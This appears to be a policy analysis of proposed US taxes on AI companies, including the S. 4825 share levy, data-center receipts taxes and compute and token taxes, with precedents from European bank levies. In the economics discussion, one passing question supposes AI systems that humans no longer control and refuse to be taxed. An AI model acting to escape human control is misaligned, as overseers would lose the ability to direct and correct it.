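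Some AI companies have already given control to people other than their investors. Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, has five classes of stock, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven co-founders control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a single Class T share. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to act through those directors.

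Under the class-by-class rule, Treasury would receive a copy of each of the two special shares. Class F has 50.1 percent of all votes, so if Treasury and the founders' company split them evenly, each would have 25.05 percent. Treasury would also have half of the Class A votes, or another 24.95 percent, for a total of exactly 50 percent. Some private shareholders wouldn't vote, so the commission could probably elect the three directors whom the founders can now choose.

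The trust and the commission would each have one Class T share. If the shares had equal votes and the two disagreed, neither could use them to elect or remove a director, and the four directors already in office would probably stay. The commission might therefore control three seats and be able to block changes to the other four.

Anthropic could dispute this. It promises in its prospectus that the special voting rights of the founders and the trust will not shrink, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. S. 4825 overrides a charter's limits on issuing shares, but it does not clearly override the charter's rules on counting votes.

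The tax might also protect the trust from the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees will have their own Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. If Treasury had half of the Class E and Class F votes, the founders and employees might need the commission's support to overrule the trust.

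Anthropic has tried to protect its mission in case the trust loses its power. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions if someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the Class T stock. S. 4825 would let public directors put the five goals ahead of that duty. Public safety is one of the goals, but a commission that cared mostly about jobs could elect directors with the same priority.

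A restructuring in October 2025 left OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint and replace its entire board. If that right comes with a special class of stock, Treasury would get matching shares, and the two owners could deadlock over every seat. If OpenAI's charter gives the right to the foundation by name, there would be no special shares to match, and Treasury could own half of OpenAI without electing a single director. Either way, the tax would halve the foundation's financial stake, leaving it less to spend on charity.

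This difference suggests a way around the tax, since S. 4825 copies shares but not contracts. Before the tax took effect, founders with extra votes could sign an agreement requiring the company to get their consent before replacing the chief executive or pausing research. They would then keep a veto over those decisions even after Treasury got half the votes. Delaware has explicitly allowed companies to make such agreements with shareholders since 2024.

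### Slowing every lab at once

A public fund that owned half of every leading American lab would have a good reason to slow them all down together, because it would own the same share of the winner as of the losers. Each lab's private owners, by contrast, gain if it beats its rivals. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a common rule for all three reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than one lab slowing down alone.

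However, S. 4825 would probably stop the commission from imposing such a rule. The bill would bar the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. AI labs compete largely by releasing better models sooner. If the public directors of three labs all voted to delay their next models by six months, this would have the effect of coordinating the labs' competition, even if each lab's directors had decided separately.

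The ban has no exception for safety, and courts might not create one. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its rule against competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. That case concerned a private group under general antitrust law, whereas the commission's legal goals would include public safety, though they would also include fair competition.

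Common safety standards would be easier to defend than a common pause. The commission could announce that, at every company, it would support only directors who required outside testing before each release. It could argue that testing is a condition of doing business, like a fire code, which competing hotels can all follow without colluding. But if the tests took three months, a lab that wanted to release sooner could reply that the policy had slowed the whole industry.

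Congress could add an exception for safety, but the exception would have to be narrow. The ban also prevents the commission from getting every AI company to raise its prices, which would make the fund richer at the expense of the companies' customers.

Sanders has since proposed a more direct way to slow AI down. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. The bill would not need public directors, and it would avoid the problem of coordinating votes because it would apply to all developers of the most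 advanced systems at once.

### The government as owner and regulator

Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, asks whether the government would pass a rule that reduced the profits of a company it partly owned, and calls this a "built-in conflict of interest" (Chalfant 2026, in *Debatable*). Under S. 4825, Treasury would house the commission and also decide how to apply the tax, and the Federal Trade Commission would have to police the breakup of companies that the government was about to own half of.

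The government already has some interest in companies' profits because it collects 21 cents of each dollar in federal corporate tax. If it owned half of a company, it would also own half of the remaining 79 cents, bringing its total interest to 60.5 cents. The conflict that worries King would be about three times as large as the existing one, at least for a profitable company.

The bill puts the shares under a separate commission, so the officials who wrote safety rules would not also vote the shares. That would help if those officials were independent. It would do less to restrain Congress, which would both write AI laws and decide how to spend the fund's payout. Norway avoids much of this conflict by investing its oil fund only abroad, in companies that its government mostly doesn't regulate. An American fund built from shares in American AI companies couldn't do the same.

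Government contracts create another conflict. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, told Chalfant that when the Defense Department owns part of a company, competitors suspect that it will favor that company's bids. The department would have a financial reason to do so. If a covered AI company bid $100 million for a contract and expected a $20 million profit, half of that profit would belong to the fund, so the government's net cost would be $90 million. A startup below the tax threshold could bid $95 million and still look more expensive. S. 4825 would create less bias between OpenAI and Anthropic, since the government would own half of each.

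The same feature weakens an objection from Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, who fears that the government could get tied to one or two AI companies and then discover that a better one exists. His objection applies more strongly to a deal with OpenAI alone than to a tax on every large AI company, although a new company with a better product might still struggle against rivals that the government half owned.

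Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, objects to "big government owning Big Tech" because he distrusts both. He would rather break up the companies, and is more open to a sovereign wealth fund. His objection is mainly to control, so a fund without votes might satisfy him. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the bill was "the most hideous form of crony capitalism." Cronyism usually means favoring well-connected companies. This bill would instead take half of their stock, though the government could later favor them to protect its investment.

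In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) similarly warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never failed. The bill's ban on bailouts covers only the fund's own money, so Congress could still rescue a company with other money. The government could also help a company less visibly, such as through large contracts or weak enforcement.

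### Other kinds of public stake

Nonvoting shares would answer Hawley's objection but not King's objection about the conflict of interest. A government that received half of an AI company's profits would have the same reason to treat it leniently whether or not it could elect directors.

A passive fund could own ordinary shares and vote them in the same proportions as the other shareholders vote theirs. If 70 percent of the other votes favored a merger, the fund would cast 70 percent of its votes for it. The government could instead give the shares directly to the public. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that this would lose much of the influence they want, since most small shareholders are passive and each would have very few votes.

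A golden share is the opposite of a nonvoting share because it gives the government a veto over certain decisions but little or no claim on profits. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, which lets it veto moves such as shifting production abroad. In an AI company, a golden share could let the government block the release of a model that had failed a safety test. The share wouldn't fund a dividend for the public, so officials would have little money at stake when they used the veto.

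President Trump has mostly bought ordinary stakes. Mint reports that his administration has announced 43 deals for shares or for rights that could become shares, and that analysts consider the legal authority for many of them untested. The largest semiconductor deal gave the government 9.9 percent of Intel without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In July, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5 percent government stake. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) connects that stake to similar concerns about regulatory conflicts. Trump later told Time magazine "I might" when asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with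 the administration.

Anthropic announced its own alternative in October. If stockholders approved, it would commit 5 percent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. The fund would be part of Anthropic, which has not yet explained how it will govern the fund or who will benefit.

| Kind of stake | Public's share of profits | Public control | Conflict for regulators |
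|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4825 | Half | Can block mergers and often elect the board | Large |
| Nonvoting shares in half the company | Half | Almost none | Just as large |
| Passive fund | Depends on its size | Almost none | Depends on its size |
| Golden share | Little or none | Veto over listed decisions | Small |
| Intel deal | About 10 percent | No board seat, few independent votes | Moderate |
| Anthropic's fund | None by right | None | Little or none |

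Bearer-Friend and Polcz oppose voluntary deals because companies could offer shares in return for lighter regulation. They expect such deals to produce nonvoting stakes or rights to revenue, which the current president or the next could cancel without asking the public. A tax would at least treat every covered company alike and set the terms in public. They also argue that companies would benefit from fixed rules, and cite the time the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline.

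They object to private bargaining, and a law could also require stakes other than the one in S. 4825. Congress could put nonvoting shares in a fund that pays for public benefits, and give golden shares to a safety regulator that receives none of the money. The regulator could use the same veto at every lab without going through seven commissioners and hundreds of directors, if Congress did not copy the ban on coordination. But if the veto covered only safety decisions, the public would lose the say over jobs and discrimination that Bearer-Friend and Polcz hoped share ownership would give it.

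## What would the tax cost in investment and competitiveness, and who would bear it?

When an AI company pays $100 in tax, the public gains what the company loses. But if the tax leads the company to cancel a project that would have been worth $100 more than it cost, nobody gets that $100. Opponents of AI taxes argue that such losses would be large, and that companies would pass much of the tax on to customers and workers.

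### Taxing what businesses buy

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the things businesses buy to make other things, because it can raise the same money with less harm to the economy by taxing what people earn or consume. This result, known as production efficiency, is the main theoretical objection to taxing computing power and data centers.

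Suppose a lab can do a job with $60 of rented computing or $62 of engineers' time. Without a tax, it rents the computing. A 5 percent tax on computing raises that price to $63, so the lab uses the engineers instead. The job now costs $2 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the lab's finished product would have raised money without giving the lab a reason to switch.

A tax on every sale in a chain does more damage because later sellers pay tax on the earlier tax. Suppose a data center sells $60 of computing to a lab, and the lab adds $40 of its own work. Without a tax, the product costs $100. With a 5 percent tax on both sales, fully passed on, the lab pays $63 for computing, its costs come to $103, and its customer pays $108.15. A company that ran its own data center and made only the final sale could charge $105. The tax therefore favors companies that own the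 whole chain, such as Google, over labs that rent computing.

The economist Brian Albrecht applies this reasoning to AI in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026). Computing is used in drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so taxing it would make all of them more expensive. He compares the tax to a 10 percent tariff on car parts, which he says can become an effective tax of 30 percent on the finished car. That exaggerates the effect of a tax that applies only once. If computing makes up 60 percent of a product's cost, a single 10 percent tax on it adds 6 percent to the price. The tax in H.R. 10044 is closer to his description, because developers and resellers could both owe it on the same tokens.

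The production efficiency argument depends on other policies already dealing with any harm to outsiders. If data centers push costs onto other users of the grid, computing is too cheap, and a tax equal to the harm makes production more efficient. Albrecht replies that computing may also benefit outsiders, since other industries use it to invent things that earn the chipmakers and labs nothing. The right correction could then be a subsidy instead of a tax. He doubts that anyone can measure these effects well enough to set either one.

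The theorem also assumes that the government can tax pure profits directly. Suppose a chipmaker with no close competitor books most of its profits in a low-tax country. A tax on its chips would distort buyers' choices, but it would also capture some of the profit that the income tax misses. In the simplest textbook case, a monopolist raises its price by only half of the tax and pays the rest.

### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

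Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what these principles imply if AI gradually takes over human work. In their first stage, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In their model, the most that a tax on labor can raise, as a share of output, is

*(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))*

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and *ε* measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum falls from 50 percent of output when *α* is one third to 18 percent of output when *α* is 80 percent.

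Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly with taxes on consumption, including the AI services that people buy for themselves. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same fraction of people's money whether they spend it now or later, so unlike a tax on the normal return to capital, it doesn't discourage saving.

| Tax or policy | What it reaches | Korinek and Lockwood's advice |
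|---|---|---|
| Token tax on consumers | Final consumption | Use it in the first stage and exempt businesses |
| Tax on computing hardware or robots | Productive capital | Mostly wait for the second stage |
| Windfall tax | Rents | Use it whenever regulators can identify the rents |
| Public fund that holds AI shares | Ownership | Start before either stage |

By this standard, most of the American proposals have the wrong base. Wyden would tax data centers, which are productive capital, and H.R. 10044 would cover AI that businesses buy. The consumer token tax from Irwin and colleagues fits best. Korinek and Lockwood's analysis excludes taxes meant to correct harm, so it isn't an argument against an electricity tax set at the cost to the grid.

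They do recognize an exception for workers. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have found that when redistribution is costly, taxing technologies that replace labor can be worth the lost efficiency, because companies then develop tools that make workers more productive. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate whom Economic Forces quotes, calls a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". But the same chips can run a program that replaces a clerk and one that helps a nurse, so a compute tax would be a crude way to steer companies toward tools that help workers. Steering also stops working once human labor has lost most of its value.

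Rents are hard to identify, particularly after a risky investment has succeeded. Suppose ten labs spend $10 billion each. Nine fail, and the tenth is worth $110 billion. The winner's owners made 11 times their money, but investors across all ten labs earned only 10 percent. If the government takes half of the winner's value as a windfall, investors as a group get back $55 billion of their $100 billion. Economists call the winner's apparent windfall a quasi-rent because it is partly payment for the risk of losing.

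In the second stage, AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of what they produce, so a tax on human consumption misses the reinvested output. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing this capital to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is *1 − β*, where *β* is how much people value consumption next year relative to this year. If *β* is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. If $100 trillion of AI-owned capital grows to $120 trillion in a year, the tax would take $4.8 trillion and leave the rest to grow. If people are less willing to wait to consume, the best rate in the same example can be about 11 percent.

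Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks the theory gives too little weight to taxing capital today. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits. He suggests that these taxes make the economic system more legitimate, and that this benefit could far exceed the lost investment. He also asks why AI systems that humans no longer controlled would let humans tax them.

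### Profits or receipts

Writers at the Tax Foundation want the government to treat AI like any other industry. If a tax takes the same fraction of profit from a data center and a shipyard, investors will choose whichever earns more before tax. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu compares an AI excise to taxing railroads in the 19th century to slow them down. He argues that the corporate income tax already covers AI profits, and that letting companies deduct all their capital and labor costs would focus that tax on profits above the normal return.

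The current system is less neutral than that when companies borrow to invest. Suppose a company borrows $100 at 10 percent interest, buys equipment with it, and gets back exactly $110 a year later. It deducts the equipment at once and saves $21 in tax. A year later, it deducts the $10 of interest from the $110 and pays 21 percent of the remaining $100, or $21. The project only broke even, but the company had the use of $21 for a year, worth $2.10 at the same interest rate. The Cato Institute calls the immediate deduction neutral treatment rather than a subsidy. That is accurate for equipment that shareholders pay for, but less accurate when the company also deducts interest on money it borrowed to buy the equipment.

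Lautz and colleagues estimate what would happen if Congress removed the immediate deduction for AI data centers, as Senator Warner has proposed. The government would collect $29.9 billion more over ten years, or $18.2 billion after allowing for a smaller economy. Long-run output would fall by less than 0.05 percent. In a $30 trillion economy, 0.05 percent is $15 billion a year, so even a much smaller loss could exceed the average annual revenue from the change. Most of that revenue would come early, because companies would still get their deductions in later years.

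A tax on receipts has no deduction for costs, so the share of profit it takes is the tax rate divided by the profit margin. At a 10 percent margin, a 3 percent tax takes 30 percent of profit.

Michel (2026) argues in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* that Wyden's tax could take all of a data center's profit. He starts with a model from Walczak's *State Taxation of Data Centers*, which places a hypothetical $1 billion data center in 12 locations. The data center has $220 million in revenue and $33 million in pretax profit, a 15 percent margin. Existing federal, state and local taxes take between 24 percent of that profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80 percent in Santa Clara County, California. A 3 percent receipts tax would add $6.6 million, or 20 percent of the profit, raising the total to 44 percent in Charlotte and 100 percent in Santa Clara County.

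However, businesses can normally deduct excise taxes from their taxable income. At the 21 percent federal rate, the deduction would save the data center about $1.4 million, so the total in Santa Clara would be about 96 percent of the original profit. If the operator also recovered half of the excise through higher prices, the total would be about 88 percent.

Santa Clara is also an extreme case. California was the only state in the study to charge sales tax on data-center equipment, according to the Tax Foundation. Walczak estimates that such a tax, at the national average rate, would cost a $1 billion data center $9.7 million a year after the first year, more than Wyden's tax would. In Papillion, Nebraska, state and local taxes on the same model data center come to $7.9 million, according to the Platte Institute's *Nebraska’s Tax Code Lets It Compete for Data Center Investment*. Adding federal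 income tax and the excise, with the deduction, would bring the total to about 56 percent of profit.

Taxes exceed 100 percent of profit only when Michel lowers the margin to 10 percent, and then in four of the 12 places. But he says that taxes on property, equipment and electricity make up most of the existing burden, and these don't fall when profits do. In Santa Clara, they would take at least 60 percent of the smaller profit before Wyden's tax applied.

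The claim that the tax could exceed all profit is therefore true only for low-margin data centers in places with high taxes. Even so, after the deduction, a tax of 3 percent of receipts would take nearly 16 percent of the original model data center's profit. Wyden's staff expect the tax to fall mainly on hyperscalers, which can better afford it. His draft would tax data centers that serve hyperscalers more heavily, although any single rate would take a larger share of profit from operators with low margins.

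### A promise not to tax again

In theory, a surprise tax on existing wealth does little damage, because the investment that produced the wealth has already been made. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing capital. For example, a 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as taking 20 percent of each. They still rule out an explicit levy on capital, because it could look like expropriation and investors might not believe it would happen only once.

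For companies that already exceed its threshold, S. 4825 would be largely a tax on past gains. But it would also cover any company that later exceeded $200 million in AI receipts, whose founders would know about the tax in advance. Suppose investors can spend $100 million on a startup with a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $1.5 billion. The expected value is $150 million, so they invest. If Treasury would take half the company upon success, the expected value falls to $75 million, so they don't invest and Treasury receives nothing.

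If the government instead paid half of the $100 million, the private investors would go ahead, because they would put in only $50 million for the same expected $75 million. Korinek and Lockwood similarly favor public funds that use tax revenue to buy stakes, because the government then shares in the gains without making the investment unprofitable.

Owners of existing companies would also wonder whether Congress might impose a second levy. If *p* is the probability that it takes another half, they can expect to keep *1 − p/2* of what a new investment earns. At a probability of 20 percent, they keep 90 percent on average, so an investment has to be worth 11 percent more than before to justify its cost. If they are certain of a second levy, it has to be worth twice as much.

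This fear could be reasonable even if the lawmakers who passed the tax meant what they said. The government wants companies to expect low taxes before they build data centers, but once the data centers are built, it can collect more without losing them. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, known as time inconsistency, in 1977. A levy on half a company would make it worse by showing that the government was willing to tax companies more heavily after they had invested.

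Congress could make the promise of a one-time tax more believable by taxing only shares that existed on a date before the bill became public. S. 4825 instead keeps taxing growing companies, both by covering new ones and by charging existing ones for each new share they issue. The stated reason for the tax also matters, because investors might believe that a payment for past use of copyrighted books would happen only once, but not that a government in need of revenue would stop after one payment.

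A contract would be a stronger commitment than a statement in the law, which a later Congress could repeal. Treasury could agree to give back some of its shares, or pay damages, if a later Congress took more than half of a company. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking contracts with savings banks when Congress changed the rules. Distributing the shares to citizens might also discourage a second levy, since millions of new private owners would lose money. If Treasury kept its half, it could take more from the private owners without giving up anything.

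### Customers, staff and savers

Who bears a cash tax depends on who has the fewest alternatives. In a competitive market, the fraction that customers pay is

*S / (S + D)*

where *S* is the percentage increase in supply when the price rises by 1 percent, and *D* is the percentage drop in what customers buy. If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, customers pay 75 percent of the tax. If *S* is 1 and *D* is 4, as it might be for a chatbot with many free rivals, they pay 20 percent. A tax on every seller is easier to pass on than a tax on one, because customers can't avoid it by switching.

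Who bears the tax can also change over time. When chips and electricity are scarce, data centers can't expand quickly, so the tax may come out of operators' profits. After several years, operators can respond by building less, which makes computing more expensive. Past taxes on other products give some idea of how much of the tax customers would end up paying, but AI prices have been falling fast enough to hide a 3 percent increase.

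A share tax would give companies little reason to raise their prices. If $20 a month is a company's most profitable price before the tax, it is still the most profitable price after Treasury owns half the company. The existing owners bear the tax on the day the company issues the new shares, and people who buy shares later lose nothing because they pay half the price.

Staff who hold stock would also lose money. Suppose an engineer is due to receive 1,000 shares worth $400 each. The tax cuts their value to $200 each, so the engineer loses $200,000. To make up for this, the company would have to give the engineer 2,000 shares instead of 1,000 and issue another 2,000 to Treasury. It might do this, at the private shareholders' expense, for a researcher with offers from other labs, but probably not for an office manager, who would then bear the loss.

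Pension savers own shares in AI companies through index funds. Suppose a saver has a quarter of a $100,000 retirement account in companies that lose half their value to the tax. The saver loses $12,500, which would have produced $625 a year at the public fund's 5 percent payout rate. That is less than the $1,045 payment that Sanders promises. On the same assumptions, a saver with about $167,000 would break even and one with $1 million would lose heavily. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the stock that households hold, so most people would gain if they received the full payment. If a pension plan guarantees a fixed benefit, the employer has to cover any shortfall, or taxpayers do if the plan is public.

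Workers who own no stock could lose too. Economic Forces argues that when investors can easily move their capital elsewhere, a tax on it falls on workers through lower wages. This depends on capital making workers more productive. A warehouse worker with fewer machines, for example, moves fewer boxes and earns less. If the taxed AI would instead have replaced a translator, the tax might protect the translator's pay but keep translation more expensive for everyone else. A tax on computing would probably lower some workers' pay and protect that of others.

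### Leaving the country

Companies can avoid each kind of tax by moving something different.

| Tax | Move that could avoid it | Move that would not |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4825 | Founding the company abroad, if the law exempts foreign companies | Building data centers abroad |
| Wyden's tax or an electricity tax | Running data centers abroad | Moving the headquarters |
| Token tax based on where customers are | Giving up American customers | Moving the company or its servers |

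S. 4825's rule on companies that move their legal home is stricter than the one for most businesses. A foreign company that takes over an American one normally counts as American only if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80 percent of it. For AI companies, the bill would lower that threshold to anything above 50 percent. If an American lab merged with a smaller foreign company and the lab's shareholders kept 55 percent, the merged company would count as American. The rule has no cutoff date, so it might also cover a company that moved while Congress was debating the bill.

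Under the regulations the bill refers to, the exemption for companies with substantial business in their new home country requires at least a quarter of their staff, pay, assets and income to be there. A lab with nearly all of its researchers in San Francisco couldn't meet that test quickly. But the rule would not stop researchers from resigning and founding a new lab in London, and it might not cover a foreign company that bought a lab's models for cash and ran them from abroad.

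For data centers, the best evidence comes from competition between American states. Researchers working for the State of Georgia estimate that 30 percent of data-center construction there happened because of a tax exemption. A 2022 study had assumed 90 percent. By Walczak's national averages, sales tax on equipment would cost a $1 billion data center about $146 million over ten years, while a 3 percent receipts tax would cost about $66 million. If companies responded in proportion to the cost, the receipts tax would drive away about 14 percent of construction.

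Even that may be too high, since moving a project from Georgia to Alabama is easier than moving it to Norway. Moving abroad would save the model data center $6.6 million a year in tax, so it would be worthwhile only if it raised the center's $187 million yearly costs by less than 3.5 percent. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff suggest that barriers other than tax may keep much of the industry in the United States. But training can be done far from customers, and Economic Forces predicts that it will move to Canada or the Gulf states if the tax there is lower.

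Taxes are also only one of the factors that determine whether a project goes ahead. Virginia kept its tax exemption for data-center equipment when it began taxing the electricity that data centers use. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) reports that a company owned by Blackstone, an investment firm, pulled out of a planned 2,100-acre campus in the state after organized local opposition and a flaw in the rezoning process.

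Some companies could avoid a receipts tax without relocating. An AI company that owns $5 billion of data centers but sells no computing may be too small for Wyden's minimum charge. If so, it would owe nothing, while a competitor that rented the same computing would probably pay part of the operator's tax through higher rent. A hospital chain could move its records from a cloud company to its own small server room, which the proposal exempts.

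### Rivals in China

Lautz and colleagues warn that new data-center taxes could erode America's lead in AI, and Michel says that Wyden's tax could end new data-center development. Neither estimates how much investment would go to China. Muresianu cites Federal Reserve research that attributes part of the income gap between Europe and the United States since 2000 to Europe's lower investment in new technology. That shows the danger of adopting AI slowly, but a 3 percent tax on AI sellers might slow adoption very little.

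The effect on competitiveness depends more on whether Chinese companies would owe the tax too. Walczak explains that a state sales tax on final purchases doesn't put local businesses at a disadvantage, because everyone selling to the same customer faces the same tax. A tax on inputs raises costs only for local producers. Suppose an American and a Chinese lab each charge $100. A 3 percent U.S. tax based on the customer's location would raise both prices to $103 in the United States and leave both at $100 in Brazil. If computing makes up half of the price, a 3 percent tax on American data centers would raise the American lab's price to $101.50 in both countries, while the Chinese lab would still charge $100.

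Open-weight Chinese models complicate this comparison, because an American company can download one and run it without buying anything from its developer. H.R. 10044 would tax only some of these users.

S. 4825 would affect competition through fundraising rather than prices. A Chinese lab could sell stock to pay for new computing without having to give the American government matching shares for free.

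### Agreements between countries

Countries that set their AI taxes separately have a reason to undercut one another. If Canada and Norway both tax computing at 3 percent, Norway could cut its rate to 1 percent and might attract enough data centers to collect more revenue than before. Canada could then cut its own rate, and both might end up with almost no revenue. An agreement on a minimum rate would remove the advantage of undercutting.

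More than 140 countries have backed a similar approach to corporate profits, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. One part of the agreement, Pillar Two, sets a minimum tax of 15 percent for companies with at least €750 million in annual revenue. If one country charges less, others can collect the difference. Pillar One would let countries tax some of the profit that companies earn from customers in those countries. If an AI company had $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit, its profit above a 10 percent margin would be $20 billion. The countries where it made sales would split the right to tax a quarter of that, or $5 billion. A country with 10 percent of the sales could tax $500 million.

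Windfall Trust would raise the global minimum tax to perhaps 25 percent and let customers' countries tax a larger share of profits. It estimates that companies now avoid between $100 billion and $240 billion in tax a year by moving profits to low-tax countries. The proposal would reach AI profits without taxing computing or unprofitable labs, though companies might split into smaller ones to stay below the thresholds. The United States is a larger obstacle. Its objections have stalled Pillar One, and its companies are now exempt from Pillar Two.

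These agreements cover taxes on profit, so excise taxes would need a separate agreement. A token tax based on the customer's location could work without one. A tax on training compute would need one most, because a training run has no customers and can take place wherever a developer can get chips and power. An agreement among Western countries could stop them from competing for that work, but it would not bind China.

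## What have similar taxes on other industries done?

Governments have taxed large banks, technology platforms and oil producers, and researchers have studied the effects on revenue, prices and the companies' behavior. Companies paid those taxes in cash, whereas S. 4825 would take shares, as Sweden's trade unions once proposed.

### Levies on bank borrowing

A bank that relies more on borrowing and less on its owners' money is more likely to fail, and its failure can hurt people who never dealt with the bank. After the 2008 crisis, 14 EU countries introduced bank levies, partly to address this risk and partly to raise money. Eleven of them taxed banks' debts, usually excluding insured deposits. The rates were low. Tax Foundation's *Bank Taxes in Europe* (2021) puts the British levy at 0.05 to 0.10 percent, so a bank with £100 billion of taxable debts would owe £50 million to £100 million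 a year.

Devereux, Johannesen and Vella (2015), in *Can taxes tame the banks?*, used the accounts of more than 2,700 European banks from 2004 to 2012 to compare those that faced a levy with those that didn't. Their main measure of safety was the capital ratio that bank supervisors use:

*capital ratio = (equity ÷ assets) ÷ average risk weight*

Riskier loans have higher risk weights. A bank with €100 billion in assets, €5 billion in equity and an average risk weight of 50 percent has a capital ratio of 10 percent. If it raises its equity to €6 billion in response to a levy on debt, the ratio becomes 12 percent. But if the bank also moves into riskier loans and its average risk weight rises to 54.5 percent, the ratio is only 11 percent.

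Real banks that were taxed did something similar. Their capital ratios rose by about 0.9 percentage points relative to untaxed banks, but they also shifted to riskier assets, which canceled around half of the safety they gained by borrowing less. When Devereux and colleagues accounted for shocks that hit some regions harder than others, the riskier assets canceled the whole gain.

The riskiest banks became little or no safer in most versions of the analysis. Devereux and colleagues suggest that a bank has less reason to be careful if its lenders expect a government rescue. They came to the same conclusion in the version of *Can taxes tame the banks?* published in *The Economic Journal* in 2019.

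Corporate income tax also counteracted the levies by favoring debt over equity, since banks can deduct interest but not dividends. At a 30 percent tax rate, borrowing €100 at 4 percent interest saves a bank €1.20 a year in tax, while a 0.05 percent levy costs it 5 cents. *Interactions between bank levies and corporate taxes* (Bremus, Schmidt and Tonzer, 2020) found that levies reduced borrowing less in countries with higher corporate taxes. S. 4825 would strengthen the bias toward debt, because its matching rule doesn't apply to loans.

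A tax on training compute would have the same weakness as a levy on debt, because it taxes only one source of risk. A lab might train smaller models but let them act online with less oversight. Devereux and colleagues could detect banks' shift to riskier assets because bank supervisors assign a risk weight to every loan. AI has no equivalent measure, so a government might see training fall and wrongly assume that the danger had fallen by as much.

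### Two American bank taxes that never passed

In January 2010, President Obama proposed a Financial Crisis Responsibility Fee to recover the cost of the bank bailout. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Information on the President's Proposal for a Financial Crisis Responsibility Fee*, the fee would have charged financial companies with more than $50 billion in assets about 0.15 percent of their liabilities each year, excluding insured deposits and some insurance liabilities. About 60 companies were above the threshold. PBS's *Obama to Announce a Tax on Biggest Banks* reported that the fee was expected to raise at least $90 billion over ten years. Crossing the threshold would have caused a jump in tax, but a small one, since a company just above it would have owed at most about $75 million a year.

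The U.S. Treasury wanted the Financial Crisis Responsibility Fee to repay taxpayers and to discourage the largest companies from taking on too much debt, two purposes that supported different tax bases. John's Senate testimony, *The Financial Crisis Responsibility Fee*, objected that most of the bailout's losses came from other programs and industries, and that some of the largest banks had accepted the money only under pressure. Elliott's testimony to the same committee, *The Proposed "Financial Crisis Responsibility Fee"*, said it was reasonable for the financial industry to bear the losses instead of the public. S. 4825 has a similar mismatch between its purpose and its tax base, because it taxes chipmakers for AI's use of other people's books.

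Later that year, congressional negotiators added a smaller charge, worth $19 billion, to the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill. They removed it within days because Scott Brown, a Republican senator whose vote they needed, objected. Obama kept proposing the fee, including a $61 billion version in his budget for 2013 (ForexLive, 2012), but Congress never passed it.

In 2014, four years after the first proposal, Representative Dave Camp, the Republican chair of the House tax-writing committee, proposed a tax closer to the one in Sanders's title. His tax reform plan included an "excise tax on systemically important financial institutions" of 0.035 percent every quarter on assets above $500 billion. A bank with $600 billion would have owed $35 million a quarter, and a bank with $501 billion would have owed $350,000. Congress's tax staff estimated that the tax would raise about $86 billion over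 ten years. The plan never came to a vote, so like the first proposal, it offers no evidence about how such a tax affects the companies that pay it.

### Banks that shrink in December

The extra capital that large banks must hold does offer such evidence. The requirement isn't a tax, but it rises in steps with a bank's score for systemic importance. Under the Basel rules, a bank that scores 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and one that scores 230 must hold 1.5 percent. For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, that one point adds $5 billion to the requirement.

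Supervisors use many year-end figures to calculate the score, which gives a bank near a step a reason to shrink in December and grow back in January. Bankers call this window dressing. The ECB (2023) found that repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds, fell sharply at large European banks at year-end.

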